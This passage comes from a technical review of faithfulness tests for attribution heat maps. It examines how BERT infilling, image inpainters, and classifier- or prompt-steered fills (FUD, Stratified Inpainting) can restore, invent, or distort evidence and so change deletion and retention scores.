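Harbecke and Alt describe the score as the value of the information that a word adds for the model. On this reading, a word that the context already implies should get a low score. "Hot" adds almost no information to "air balloons", so its score should be near zero even when the classifier's weights are random. A score that stays near zero in the weight-randomization test would then not be evidence of a fault.

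That definition is coherent, but it doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on a word, which is the purpose of a deletion test. The information that "hot" adds to its context depends mainly on the language, and would be just as small for a classifier that looked only at "hot". The definition also works badly for phrases. "Hot", "air" and "balloons" each add very little once the other two are known, so all three get almost no credit, although the sentence would mean something else without them. Plain deletion can also miss redundant words, but only if the classifier itself can make the same prediction without them.

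Kim and colleagues' evidence for using likely replacements comes from SST-2, where people had tagged individual words as positive, negative or neutral. Across 500 explanations, neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 when a padding token replaced the word. A lower score is better because neutral words shouldn't matter much, but if BERT often restores neutral words, that alone would lower their scores. Restoration is a weaker explanation for a second result. Across 100 sentences, the ten highest-scoring words included 72% of the words tagged positive with input marginalization, against 64% with the padding token. Kim and colleagues did not compare their method with plain deletion. Pham and colleagues did, and in all three datasets plain deletion overlapped more with the words that people had marked.

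Harbecke and Alt compared their scores with those from plain deletion and found average correlations of 0.60 for judging whether one sentence implies another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Agreement is probably lowest for grammar because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical. The correlations show that the two methods differ, but not which is more faithful. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there is no general way to evaluate explanations.

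### One missing word or many

The argument for infilling assumes that a missing word upsets the classifier. Pham and colleagues measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost when single words were missing, and how much they lost on the heavily cut texts that another method, LIME, uses:

| Loss of accuracy in percentage points | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
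| One word replaced by BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| About half the words deleted, as in LIME | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Deleting one word does little damage, so infilling has little to correct. But accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes only when the predicted label does. The padding token in the "great fun" example lowered the positive score without changing the label, and an attribution method would still count that drop as importance.

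The e-SNLI column shows that infilling can itself lower accuracy. Replacing a word lowers accuracy about as much as deleting it, even though BERT restores the original word in about 59% of cases. If that rate applies to e-SNLI, the entire loss comes from the other 41% of sentences, where accuracy falls by about 12 points. One new word can turn an entailment into a contradiction, as when "men" becomes "women".

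LIME removes many words at once. It creates random versions of a text with about half the words missing, and scores each word by comparing the classifier's output when the word is present and when it is absent. Pham and colleagues made 1,000 versions of each text and filled every gap with BERT's top suggestion. They then evaluated the heat maps with ROAR, the test that retrains the classifier after each removal. Lower accuracy means that the heat map had found more of the useful words:

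| Words removed | LIME with deletion | LIME with BERT fills |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.51% | 73.99% |
| 20% | 75.30% | 72.22% |
| 30% | 77.45% | 70.82% |

The version with BERT fills also did better in two variants of ROAR where a language model replaced the removed words, although in one of these the gap at 30% was only 0.09 points. Agreement with human highlights did not improve. For single words, input marginalization and plain deletion did not differ significantly under ROAR in five of six comparisons, and plain deletion was better by 1.6 points in the other.

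Infilling plausibly helps most when half the text is missing, because deletion does serious damage then and BERT has less context to recover any particular word. But since ROAR tests retrained classifiers, the LIME result shows only that BERT fills help locate useful words in the data, not that the original classifier relied on them.

### Newer classifiers and newer infilling models

Pham and colleagues (2022) tested only classifiers fine-tuned for one task. Many people now give a general-purpose language model an instruction instead, and such models may react differently to missing words. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google language model, one fine-tuned on film reviews and the other trained to follow instructions in general. They altered 10% to 50% of the words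 in each review and counted an input as out of distribution if it was less likely under the model than 99% of the original reviews.

Deleting words put between 0.3% and 2.3% of the inputs out of distribution for the fine-tuned version, depending on which attribution method chose the words. For the instruction-following version, the range was 19.9% to 81.4% with deletion and 93.3% to 98.5% with a mask token. When other language models filled in the words, with instructions to aim for a different label, the figure was 10.9% or less.

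So the small effect of deletion that Pham and colleagues found may not carry over to instruction-following models, although Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh altered many words at once and measured something other than accuracy. The low figures for the fine-tuned version should also be read with caution. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute them to fine-tuning erasing the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise odd text. A model that can no longer recognise broken sentences could still score them unreliably.

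Fixed tokens are still common in work on current language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token and claims that this introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts. The Gemma results make that claim doubtful for any instruction-following model that has not been checked.

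The removal rule also still affects the verdict. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ran retention tests on seven language models, comparing each explanation with random word sets of the same size. They either deleted the words outside the explanation or replaced them with words from other texts. For one Llama model on e-SNLI, the explanation beat the random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Across 28 such comparisons, changing the rule moved five explanations across the threshold for positive evidence. The replacement words were chosen without regard to context, so the results don't show how often a newer generator would restore a word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that results depend on how words are removed, and recommends using the same method throughout a comparison.

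No one appears to have repeated the restoration count or the weight-randomization test with a newer infilling model. The closest evidence is in *LIME-LLM* by Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026). They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps in LIME and compared the resulting heat maps with words that people had marked in 150 texts, using a measure on which random ranking scores 0.5. On film reviews, the score was 0.681 with Claude, 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. The BERT-based classifier was the same each time, so the choice of generator still affects the explanation.

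Their prompts make the generator's role even larger. Half of the fills had to preserve the predicted label, which in effect asked the generator to reconstruct the evidence. The other half had to push towards a different label, and for these the method preferentially masked words that already looked important, such as strong sentiment words. A heat map built this way may agree with human judgments partly because the language model has learned which words carry sentiment, whether or not the classifier uses them.

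Mihaila and colleagues also describe a failure they call the infilling trap. A language model told to change the label of a negative review may replace "terrible" with "poor" instead of a word like "great". They added a rule to the prompt that forbids synonyms for important words. A count of exact matches would miss this failure, just as it would miss "fantastic" in place of "great".

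## Image generators that restore or invent evidence

An inpainter almost never restores the exact pixels a tester removed, but it can restore the same kind of evidence, much as a language model may fill in "poor" where "terrible" was deleted. How often this happens depends on what the hole covers and what surrounds it.

DeepFill-v1, the GAN inpainter that both Chang and colleagues and Agarwal and Nguyen used, takes a 256-by-256-pixel image and a mask that marks the hole. Its contextual attention step uses features from the retained patches to fill the hole. Diffusion inpainters do something similar through self-attention, which lets every position in the image, including those in the hole, draw information from every other position. Both designs build the fill from what the tester left in the picture, so if half a goldfish remains, the natural completion is the other half.

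### The shape of the hole

Scattered holes are the easiest to repair, because every missing pixel still has original pixels next to it. Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, filled the gaps in several ways and recorded the classifier's probability for the correct class. Their two learned generators, the VAE and the GAN, kept this probability higher than any simpler fill did. Chang and colleagues count this as a success, since removing random pixels shouldn't remove the object. But in a deletion test, if the heat map scatters the important pixels, the same repair hides the effect of removing them.

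A hole that covers part of an object leaves the generator a strong hint, as with the freight car that DeepFill-v1 completed, but the hint isn't always enough. In Agarwal and Nguyen's photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, the classifier often stayed confident when the inpainter replaced random regions, but not when one of those regions included the dog's eye. If the hole covers the whole object, the generator has only the surroundings to copy. When Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-by-53-pixel patch across a photograph of a nail and inpainted each position, the score for "nail" fell substantially only where the patch covered the nail.

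A single deletion curve can pass through all these stages. The first slice may remove a few scattered pixels that the inpainter restores, and a later one may remove the last trace of the object. In that case the curve stays high at first and then drops suddenly, and where it drops depends partly on when too little of the object remains for the inpainter to restore it.

Restored evidence affects comparisons between heat maps, because some attribution methods produce solid blobs and others produce scattered dots. Suppose two maps each select half of a goldfish's pixels, and the classifier relies equally on both halves. The classifier's score falls by 0.02 when the fill contains a fish and by 0.8 when it doesn't. If the inpainter restores the fish in 95% of fills for the scattered map and 50% for the solid one, the infilled deletion scores are about 0.06 and 0.41. The solid map scores about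 seven times better only because the inpainter has more trouble restoring the fish in a solid hole.

### Deleting the object or inventing the scene

The opposite kind of hole removes everything around an object and leaves only the object. A retention test creates such holes whenever the heat map highlights the object, and so did the method Chang and colleagues used to make their heat maps. They considered two searches. The deletion search looks for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the score, and the preservation search looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the inpainter replaces everything else.

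They chose preservation because deletion gave them more artifacts in the heat maps. An ImageNet classifier has 999 other classes, so there are many ways to lower the score for one class, including small meaningless changes that happen to fool the network. Raising the score for a particular class by accident is harder. They also thought background texture might be easier for a generator to paint.

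Agarwal and Nguyen came to the opposite view with the same inpainter. They outlined birds in ImageNet photographs with a segmentation model, which labels each pixel as part of an object or not. When DeepFill-v1 filled the area inside the outline, the results looked like ordinary scenes without a bird. When it filled everything except the bird, it pasted feathers and beaks into the background because the bird was the only thing it could copy from.

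These pasted features can distort a retention test. If the "background" is full of feathers, the classifier may stay confident even when the retained part alone would not have been enough. The heat map then scores well because of evidence that the inpainter copied. Chang and colleagues' map for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, highlights part of the net around it, and they suggest that the classifier uses the net as context. That may be right, but the net could also have scored highly because it helped the inpainter paint a suitable scene.

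Agarwal and Nguyen built their method around deletion and compared it with Chang and colleagues' preservation method. They scored the maps with an ordinary deletion test that set pixels to zero, so the inpainter played no part in the scoring. On ImageNet, the area under the curve was 0.131 for their method and 0.164 for the preservation method, where lower is better. They take this as support for deletion, but part of the advantage comes from how their method searches for the region. Its search differs from the preservation method's, and it reached 0.153 with plain blur and no inpainter. The pasted feathers are better evidence against preservation than these scores.

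Chang and colleagues' objection to deletion also applies less strongly with a good inpainter, because they saw the worst artifacts when a weak fill, the average colour, replaced the removed part.

### How much better inpainting removes a bird

Agarwal and Nguyen's strongest evidence for infilling is their test with the cut-out birds. They claim it shows that blurred or greyed-out objects remain three times more recognizable to classifiers than inpainted ones. The factor is three for blur but only 1.5 for grey. The test used Inception-v3, a different classifier from the one their heat maps explained.

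They also compared each altered photograph with the original using LPIPS, the measure based on a trained network's responses, where a higher value means the images are less alike. Inpainting and grey scored nearly the same, at 3.21 and 3.19, while blur scored 2.42. Blur is a poor way to remove evidence. When they blurred 2,000 entire photographs, the classifier still gave the correct class an average score of 0.32.

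Random noise did better than inpainting in this test, although the bird's outline was still visible. The noise may have confused the classifier, so a low rate doesn't prove that a fill removed the bird cleanly. It is also unclear why the classifier still got some inpainted photographs right. It may have recognized a species from its habitat, and only in that case would a tester learn something about the classifier. Otherwise, the inpainter may have painted a bird back, or the outline may have missed some of the plumage.

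### Objects that come back

Diffusion inpainters often fail to produce a clean background even when the hole covers the whole object. In *ReMOVE*, Chandrasekar, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) show how Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, fills the same holes when only the random seed changes. Most of their examples contain a new object where the old one was, and some contain background. They found the same problem in other tools built on Stable Diffusion, while some commercial inpainters did better. These examples were selected, so they don't establish how often this happens, but they show that a deletion score based on one fill per hole depends heavily on chance.

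Their main concern is measurement. A common check compares the edited picture with a text description to detect whether the original object has gone, but it doesn't show whether background or another object replaced it. A deletion test has the same limitation, because the score for "goldfish" falls in both cases. Their own measure compares the average features of the filled region with those of the rest of the picture. In a study with 20 people, it matched participants' preferences between two fills 74.7% of the time. It would be less useful for a deletion test on a tank full of goldfish, because a fill that added another goldfish would also match the rest of the picture very well.

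*Erase Diffusion*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, starts from the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2 and reports how often that model successfully removes objects. In the paper's example, a user erases a slice of pizza and the model paints another slice where a clean plate should be. GPT-4o, a model that can read images, judged the removal successful in only 27.8% of cases. GPT-4o makes mistakes, and the figure doesn't separate returned objects from new ones or from smears. Even so, a rate this low is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that inpainting removes things.

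Liu and colleagues trace the problem to training. Developers take an ordinary photograph, hide a region with a mask, add noise and train the model to recover the original. The mask is often random and sometimes follows an object's outline. Whenever it covers an object, the training rewards the model for painting that object back, with no signal that a user wants it removed. GAN inpainters also learn by restoring hidden parts of photographs, so DeepFill-v1 probably succeeds with whole birds more because no hints of the bird remain than because of any training in removal.

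Two further mechanisms strengthen the effect. A hole shaped like a dog suggests a dog, so the mask's outline can produce a faint object in the early denoising steps. Self-attention then focuses on that object and reinforces it. When the picture contains several similar objects, the model also attends to the others while it fills the hole.

Leftover information can also come from the image the generator starts with. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues started from the original image with only some noise added, instead of from pure noise, and the standard model restored the object. A tester who uses this common shortcut gives the generator part of the evidence that the test is supposed to remove.

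Their remedy changes both training and attention. They cut objects out of photographs, paste them onto background elsewhere in the same photograph and train the model to make them fade. They also stop positions inside the hole from attending to each other. GPT-4o's success rate rises to 78.5% with the new training alone, 73.0% with the attention change alone and 83.4% with both.

The standard model nevertheless had the best score on FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. It scored 3.8, and the improved model scored 6.5 (lower is better). A tester who picks an inpainter for its realism could easily pick one that puts objects back.

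Pointing the model towards the surroundings doesn't fully solve this, because the surroundings contain objects too. *EraseLoRA* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods which redirect attention out of the hole treat everything outside it as background, and so copy neighbouring objects into it. The paper measured how closely the filled region resembled the foreground in 200 photographs. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.286, and two attention-based methods lowered this only to 0.276 and 0.255. EraseLoRA uses a multimodal language model to list which visible things are objects and which are background, then adapts the generator to that photograph's background. This lowered the score to 0.151. Using a larger generator alone made little difference. FLUX.1, which has about five times as many parameters, scored 0.273 without EraseLoRA and 0.146 with it. These scores measure resemblance, not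 the share of fills that contain an object.

All three papers apply the standards of photo editing, where the right fill is an empty background. Conditional infilling is meant to produce what could plausibly have been there, and another slice of pizza is plausible on a plate that holds pizza. Even a perfect model of photographs would therefore produce some fills that these papers count as failures. Training a generator to prefer background reduces reconstruction, but the score then compares the original image with an emptier one rather than a typical one.

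### Three ways a fill can move the score

An imperfect fill can restore evidence for the class under test, introduce artifacts such as smears and pasted texture, or add evidence for another class. Restored evidence makes the deletion score too small, while artifacts can make it larger or smaller. Evidence for another class usually makes it larger, because the classifier's probabilities add up to 1 and a new object that raises another class's probability leaves less for the class under test.

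Suppose a classifier gives "goldfish" 0.9 on the original photograph and responds to four kinds of fill as follows:

| What appears in the hole | Score for "goldfish" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| plain water | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| another goldfish | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| a crab | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| smeared orange texture | 0.55 | 0.35 |

An inpainter that always paints water gives a deletion score of 0.60. One that paints a goldfish a third of the time and a crab otherwise gives 0.59, although none of its fills leaves the scene without an animal. The two errors cancel, so the average looks like that of a clean removal. The spread of scores across fills, and the class that gained the probability "goldfish" lost, would reveal the difference without extra model runs.

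Plausible additions change a second model's output. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) damaged a region of each image, repaired it with one of three versions of Stable Diffusion, and passed the result to captioning models that stayed the same throughout. After repair, one caption changed from "a man in a blue shirt" to "a woman in a blue shirt", and another described a blue and white plane as "a blue truck with a tail". Both repaired images looked coherent. A classifier's score for "man" or "plane" would probably have fallen too, and a tester would have attributed the whole drop to the missing pixels.

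The average effect was mostly small. On 4,000 Flickr photographs with the centre blanked out, repairs by the two older versions lowered the generated captions' similarity to human captions by 0.6% to 4.6%, depending on the captioning model. But the inpainter's prompt on this dataset was the photograph's human caption, which described what to put back. Without that help, the generated captions would probably have changed more.

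With Stable Diffusion 3, the drop was 18% for one captioning model and 25% for another. These drops probably reflect artifacts more than plausible substitutions. Yashwante and colleagues had to run this version at a reduced setting because at higher ones it overwrote large parts of the picture or left the hole blank. Its pixel error was more than twice that of the older versions, but it scored better than they did on SSIM, which measures structural similarity, so a tester who relied on SSIM would have missed the problem.

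They also compared a separate image network's attention patterns on the images before and after repair. The patterns changed more inside the repaired region than outside it, and most in the network's later layers. This suggests that the new content caused the changes, rather than a general loss of image quality.

Simple fills also cause artifacts, and infilling has an advantage here. When Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out random regions of 200 photographs, 500 times each, the classifier labelled about a fifth of the results jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a frilly grey mushroom). It was reacting to the pattern of grey patches. With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly. On 1,000 photographs, filling a patch entirely outside the object changed the score by an average of 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with inpainting. Some of that difference must come from the strangeness of grey, but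 an inpainter that restores useful background would also shrink the change.

### A generator that has seen only healthy tissue

A generator may restore deleted objects because it learned to produce them from its training images, so one remedy is to train it on images without them. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, did this for microscope images of lymph nodes, where a classifier checks patches of tissue for tumours. They trained a diffusion model only on normal tissue and used it to fill the regions that heat maps marked as important. The method repeats some denoising steps so that the fill blends with the retained pixels.

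They ran deletion tests on 100 tumour patches with seven heat-map methods and six removal rules. As a reference, they ranked the heat maps by overlap with the tumour areas marked in the dataset. Their fill put five of the seven methods in the same position as the reference ranking. They report this as 71% accuracy, against 42% for the best alternative. The table compares their fill with blur, one of the rules that placed three correctly. A lower area is better.

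| Heat-map method | Overlap with marked tumour | Area, healthy-tissue fill | Area, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Grad | 0.690 | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.648 | 0.599 | 0.536 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.647 | 0.601 | 0.590 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.646 | 0.606 | 0.536 |
| Score-CAM | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.609 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.565 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.426 | 0.862 | 0.851 |

The 71% is weak evidence. All six removal rules rank Full-Grad first and Eigen-CAM last, so the whole difference comes from the order of the five methods in between. Their overlaps with marked tumour lie within 0.005 of each other, so another sample of patches could easily reorder them. In addition, this overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

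Afshar and colleagues also report that their fills stay closer to the original patches than other fills do. On the first and most important region, the LPIPS distance was 0.038 for their fill and 0.070 for blur. They treat a small distance as a sign that the image still looks natural, while Agarwal and Nguyen treat a large distance on the same kind of measure as a sign that the object is gone. Both readings are reasonable, and a perfect reconstruction of the tumour would have a distance of zero, so this distance is not enough to tell whether a fill is good for a deletion test.

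Training the generator only on tumour-free images makes it less likely to reconstruct a tumour. It still could, because the fill has to blend with retained tissue that may be cancerous. Cancerous tissue is also unlike anything in the training data, so fills may be least reliable where tumour surrounds the hole. Afshar and colleagues acknowledge that the filled regions may not always make sense in their surroundings.

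This score also has a different meaning from the one defined earlier. The generator now fills the gap with healthy tissue instead of what was probably there, which in a tumour patch would often be more tumour. The score therefore estimates how far the tumour probability would fall if the marked tissue were healthy, and a pathologist may well find that more useful. This approach works here because there are only two classes and "healthy" is the obvious alternative to "tumour". A classifier with 1,000 classes would need a separate generator for each class tested, such as one trained without goldfish to test "goldfish", and someone would have to decide what should fill the gap instead.

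## Steering the fill away from the predicted class

Training a separate generator for every class under test is rarely practical. Two newer tests instead steer a general-purpose generator while it fills in the deleted region. FUD (Faithfulness Under the Distribution) pushes the fill away from the predicted class, and Stratified Inpainting steers it toward a specific other class. Either could stop the generator from painting the goldfish back in, but both introduce new influences on the score.

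### How FUD fills the gap

Zhu and colleagues presented FUD at ICLR 2026. It is a retention test, so higher scores are better. Like other diffusion inpainters, it starts with noise in the gap and makes the image more natural step by step, copying the retained pixels back after each step. Late in the process, a class term also pushes the image toward a lower probability of the predicted class.

Each step first turns the current image x_t into

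x_(t−1) = x_t + c · [∇ log P(x_t) − ∇ log P(y | x_t)] + √(2c) · ε.

P(x_t) is how likely the image is among real photographs, y is the predicted class, c is the step size and ε is fresh noise. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of pixel change that raises a quantity fastest, so the minus sign moves the image away from y. The first gradient comes from the diffusion model and the second from a classifier. In practice, Zhu and colleagues use a faster sampler with 100 steps, which takes about four seconds per image.

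The class term starts late because a classifier's reaction to near-noise is meaningless, but how late is unclear. In the experiment that supports the timing, the term acts only during the last 5% of the steps. But according to the main text, evidence for the class has not yet appeared when the term starts, which fits an early start better. The pseudocode has the term on at the beginning and off at the end, probably because a condition is reversed. If the last 5% is right, the diffusion model has normally determined what is in the picture by then, so the steering can do little more than retouch a goldfish that the model has already restored.

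### What steering does to the average

Ordinary infilling can score a wrong map almost as high as the right one, and steering addresses this problem. In the two-variable example, the classifier reads only X1, but the generator restores X1 from X2 in 95% of fills. Suppose the classifier gives 0.98 when X1 is 1 and 0.02 when X1 is 0. On the input (1, 1), the right map, which keeps X1, scores 0.98 in a retention test. The wrong map, which keeps only X2, scores 0.93 with ordinary infilling. If the same classifier fully steers the fill, the wrong map's score drops to 0.29 and the right map's stays at 0.98.

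This happens because subtracting ∇ log P(y | x) amounts to dividing each fill's probability by the classifier's score for it. If the tested classifier f steers from start to finish at normal strength, a fill z gets a weight proportional to G(z | x_R) / f(x_R, z). The average score over the steered fills is then

1 / E[1 / f(x_R, z)], with z drawn from the unsteered G.

This is the harmonic mean of the unsteered scores, and low values dominate it. In the example, E[1/f] is 0.95/0.98 + 0.05/0.02, or about 3.47, so the harmonic mean is about 0.29.

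The same property makes a steered score sensitive to rare low-scoring fills. If one unsteered fill in a hundred scores 0.001, the steered average can't exceed about 0.09, however high the other 99 score.

Steering can also overshoot. Zhu and colleagues want a fill that adds no new evidence for the class, and they introduce the class term through an imagined distribution whose gradient is the opposite of the classifier's. Taken literally, that would weight each fill by 1 − f, the probability of any other class. But the update rule subtracts the gradient of a logarithm, which gives a weight of 1/f instead. The two can produce very different fills. Suppose that an unsteered generator paints water, goldfish and crabs in the proportions below:

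| What appears in the hole | Score for "goldfish" | Unsteered | Weighted by 1 − f | Weighted by 1/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain water | 0.30 | 60% | 76% | 27% |
| another goldfish | 0.88 | 30% | 6% | 5% |
| a crab | 0.02 | 10% | 18% | 68% |
| **Average score** | | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Both weightings nearly eliminate the goldfish, but with 1/f a crab appears in two-thirds of the fills, because 1/f still gives more weight to lower scores after the goldfish is gone.

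FUD steers too briefly to reach this extreme, and Zhu and colleagues see no features of another class in the four photographs they show, even with 90% of the pixels removed. But their settings list a steering strength of 4 instead of 1. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) cites a proof that strengths other than 1 don't generally correspond to any valid probability distribution, so it is hard to say what distribution the average is taken over.

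### When the tested classifier steers

A fill can score low without containing a crab. Changes that people can barely see can make a classifier misclassify a photograph. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples and usually make them by following the classifier's gradient, which is also how FUD steers the fill. According to *DiG IN* (2024), this similarity is why it is hard to generate images that show what would change a classifier's decision.

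Ordinary training does little to prevent the problem. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* also cites a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. A classifier can therefore be very accurate while its gradient for "goldfish" points towards meaningless patterns. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that steering with an off-the-shelf network is more sensitive to such gradients than steering with a network trained for the purpose.

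*DocVCE* (2025), which generates altered document images to explain classifiers, reports that direct steering generally produces adversarial examples. To address this, it compares the classifier's gradient, patch by patch, with a second gradient derived from the generator, and filters out the parts where the two conflict. FUD's update rule has no such filter.

Zhu and colleagues don't test the low-ranked pixels on their own, partly because the class term "would tend to amplify adversarial effects and destabilise the metric". But when FUD keeps the high-ranked pixels, the same term acts on the filled region, which can make up 90% of the image.

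The test therefore uses the classifier's gradient to choose the fill and the same classifier's score for that fill as the result. That score may measure how well the retained pixels withstand an attack through the rest of the image, rather than how much the classifier relied on them in the original photograph. A heat map could do well by keeping the pixels through which the classifier is easiest to fool, because the steering can't change them.

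All this assumes that the tested classifier steers the fill, as in the derivation. But the experimental settings list a file called 256x256_classifier.pt, while the tested classifiers are ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier. The generator comes from OpenAI's guided-diffusion release, and a copy of that release's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of research software, lists a classifier file with the same name. This suggests that a separate network steers the fill. The late start fits the derivation better, however. According to *GUIDE* (2024), the original version of this kind of steering used a classifier trained on noisy images, and such a classifier wouldn't need the delay.

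The settings also include a weight for classifier-free guidance, which *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes as combining a generator's predictions with and without a class label. FUD's generator doesn't take class labels, so it is unclear what this weight does.

With a separate steering network, the tested classifier no longer influences the fills, but the score depends on three models. Suppose the tested classifier recognises a tench by the net around it, while the steering network recognises it by the fish. The steering would push the fill away from showing the fish but might let the generator restore the net. The tested classifier would then stay confident, even if the heat map had wrongly ranked the net as unimportant.

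### Realistic fills and smooth curves

The timing experiment shows most directly what steering does. Zhu and colleagues measured how closely the classifier's confidence followed the share of pixels retained at successive points in the denoising. The measure stayed flat while the diffusion model ran alone, rose sharply when steering began, and levelled off within 30 to 40 steps. They take this as support for their schedule.

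The rise could mean that steering removes evidence the fill would otherwise restore, revealing the effect of the missing pixels. But a larger hole also gives the steering more pixels to alter, which would lower the score for any heat map. Testing a random heat map would help to separate these explanations. If the classifier's confidence fell almost as steeply with the random map, the steering would probably be causing most of the decline. Zhu and colleagues' tables cover eleven attribution methods but no random heat map. Basu and Chakraborty made this comparison for text, using random word sets.

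Zhu and colleagues' main results concern realism, which they measured by using an out-of-distribution detector to tell the altered images from ordinary photographs. They report AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random altered image as stranger than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For ResNet-50, AUROC was 0.8974 with the usual insertion and deletion images and 0.6863 with FUD's. For ViT-B/16, it fell from 0.8784 to 0.6450. FUD's advantage over other recent tests is smaller. ROAD, which fills holes with noisy averages of neighbouring pixels, scored 0.7123 on ResNet-50, and a 2024 protocol by Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues scored 0.6675 on ViT-B/16.

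The detector does rate FUD's images as less unusual. But a generator that returned every original photograph unchanged would get the best possible score, 0.5, and would be useless for testing a heat map.

The image-quality scores have the same weakness. FUD's images reached an SSIM of 0.948 out of 1 when half the pixels were masked according to Integrated Gradients, a common attribution method. Zhu and colleagues don't name the image they compared against, but it is probably the original photograph, because in their appendix they measure pixel distance from the original and describe the final image as visually close to it, with the masked region restored.

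The same images had a PSNR, a measure of pixel error, of 34.0. If the original is the reference, the fill came very close to it, with a typical error of about 5 brightness levels out of 255 across the whole image. Since the retained half is exact, the error in the filled half is about 7 levels. Integrated Gradients usually produces scattered dots, so the holes were probably easy to fill. Zhu and colleagues count the resemblance as fidelity, but in a retention test it can also keep a map that discards the goldfish from scoring badly.

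Across all methods and masking levels, the average SSIM was 0.75, against 0.27 for insertion and deletion. The paper describes this experiment as masking the top-ranked pixels, although FUD elsewhere removes the lowest-ranked ones. If it did mask the top-ranked pixels, the high similarity is more worrying, because the generator would have been restoring the pixels ranked most important in the heat maps.

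Zhu and colleagues also value smooth curves, which they assess with Kendall's τ. It compares every pair of removal steps and is 1 if the classifier's confidence always falls as more pixels are removed. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, τ rose from 0.22 with the usual deletion images to 0.69 with FUD, which means the share of pairs in the expected order rose from about 61% to 85%. FUD had the higher τ for all eleven attribution methods on both classifiers.

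A high τ shows that the curve falls steadily, but a steady fall from 0.90 to 0.88 counts as much as one from 0.90 to 0. A low τ may also have a harmless cause. In an ordinary deletion test, a good map can bring the score close to zero after a few steps, and tiny changes then scramble the order of the remaining scores. Integrated Gradients had the second-best deletion score of the eleven methods. FIG had the worst FUD score but a τ of 0.85 on ResNet-50, well above that of Integrated Gradients, which ranked third on FUD. So even by FUD's ranking, a high τ doesn't identify a good heat map.

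The choice of test changes the ranking. The attribution method ISA ranked first under insertion but tenth under FUD, while BIG moved from fifth to first. Across the eleven methods, the two rankings are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation about −0.02), even though both tests reward keeping important pixels. Zhu and colleagues conclude that FUD clarifies which methods are more trustworthy, but they don't check its ranking against a classifier whose reasoning they know.

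*AttributionLab* (2023) makes such a comparison possible. It designs networks and data together, so the features the network uses are known, and then measures how well heat maps match those features. A tester could rank heat maps by that match and check whether FUD ranks them in the same order. This would show directly whether steering helps, though success on a designed network might not carry over to ResNet-50.

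### Asking for the runner-up class

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, steer with a text prompt instead of a gradient. Their test, Stratified Inpainting, works like this:

1. Find the classifier's second choice for the photograph, such as "crab" for a picture it labels "goldfish".
2. Mask the most important 10% of the image according to the heat map, in patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
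3. Ask Stable Diffusion to fill the hole, using the name of the second class as the prompt.
4. Count a success if the classifier now puts that class first, and a failure otherwise.
5. Repeat with larger masks, up to 50%.

The prompt doesn't depend on the classifier's gradient, which removes the most direct way to produce adversarial fills. Ordinary deletion tests accept a change to any class, so a grey patch that turns a goldfish into a jigsaw puzzle counts in the heat map's favour. Cohen and colleagues reject such changes. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do something similar for text by steering a language model towards a different label.

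The method can still succeed without removing any evidence for the original class. If Stable Diffusion paints a large, convincing crab in a patch of empty water, the classifier may switch to "crab" even though the whole goldfish is still visible. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% of the image because beyond that the model often succeeds by adding another object. This limit reduces the problem, but a crab can easily fit into 10% or 20% of a photograph.

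A failure is also ambiguous, because it scores zero whether the heat map missed the important pixels, Stable Diffusion drew a poor crab, or the classifier's prediction changed to a third class.

Cohen and colleagues tried to limit the generator's failures by leaving out classes it can't draw. For each class, they generated 20 images from its name and kept the class if the tested classifier recognised at least half of them. This left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and the older VGG, and 704 for ViT-B/16. The filter is sensible, but it checks whether Stable Diffusion can draw a crab from scratch, which is easier than fitting one into an irregular hole beside a goldfish. A class can also pass even if the classifier doesn't recognise half of its images. The omitted classes probably include many that are hard to tell apart, such as similar breeds of dog, which Stable Diffusion often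 draws wrongly.

### The shape of the hole and the rank of SmoothGrad

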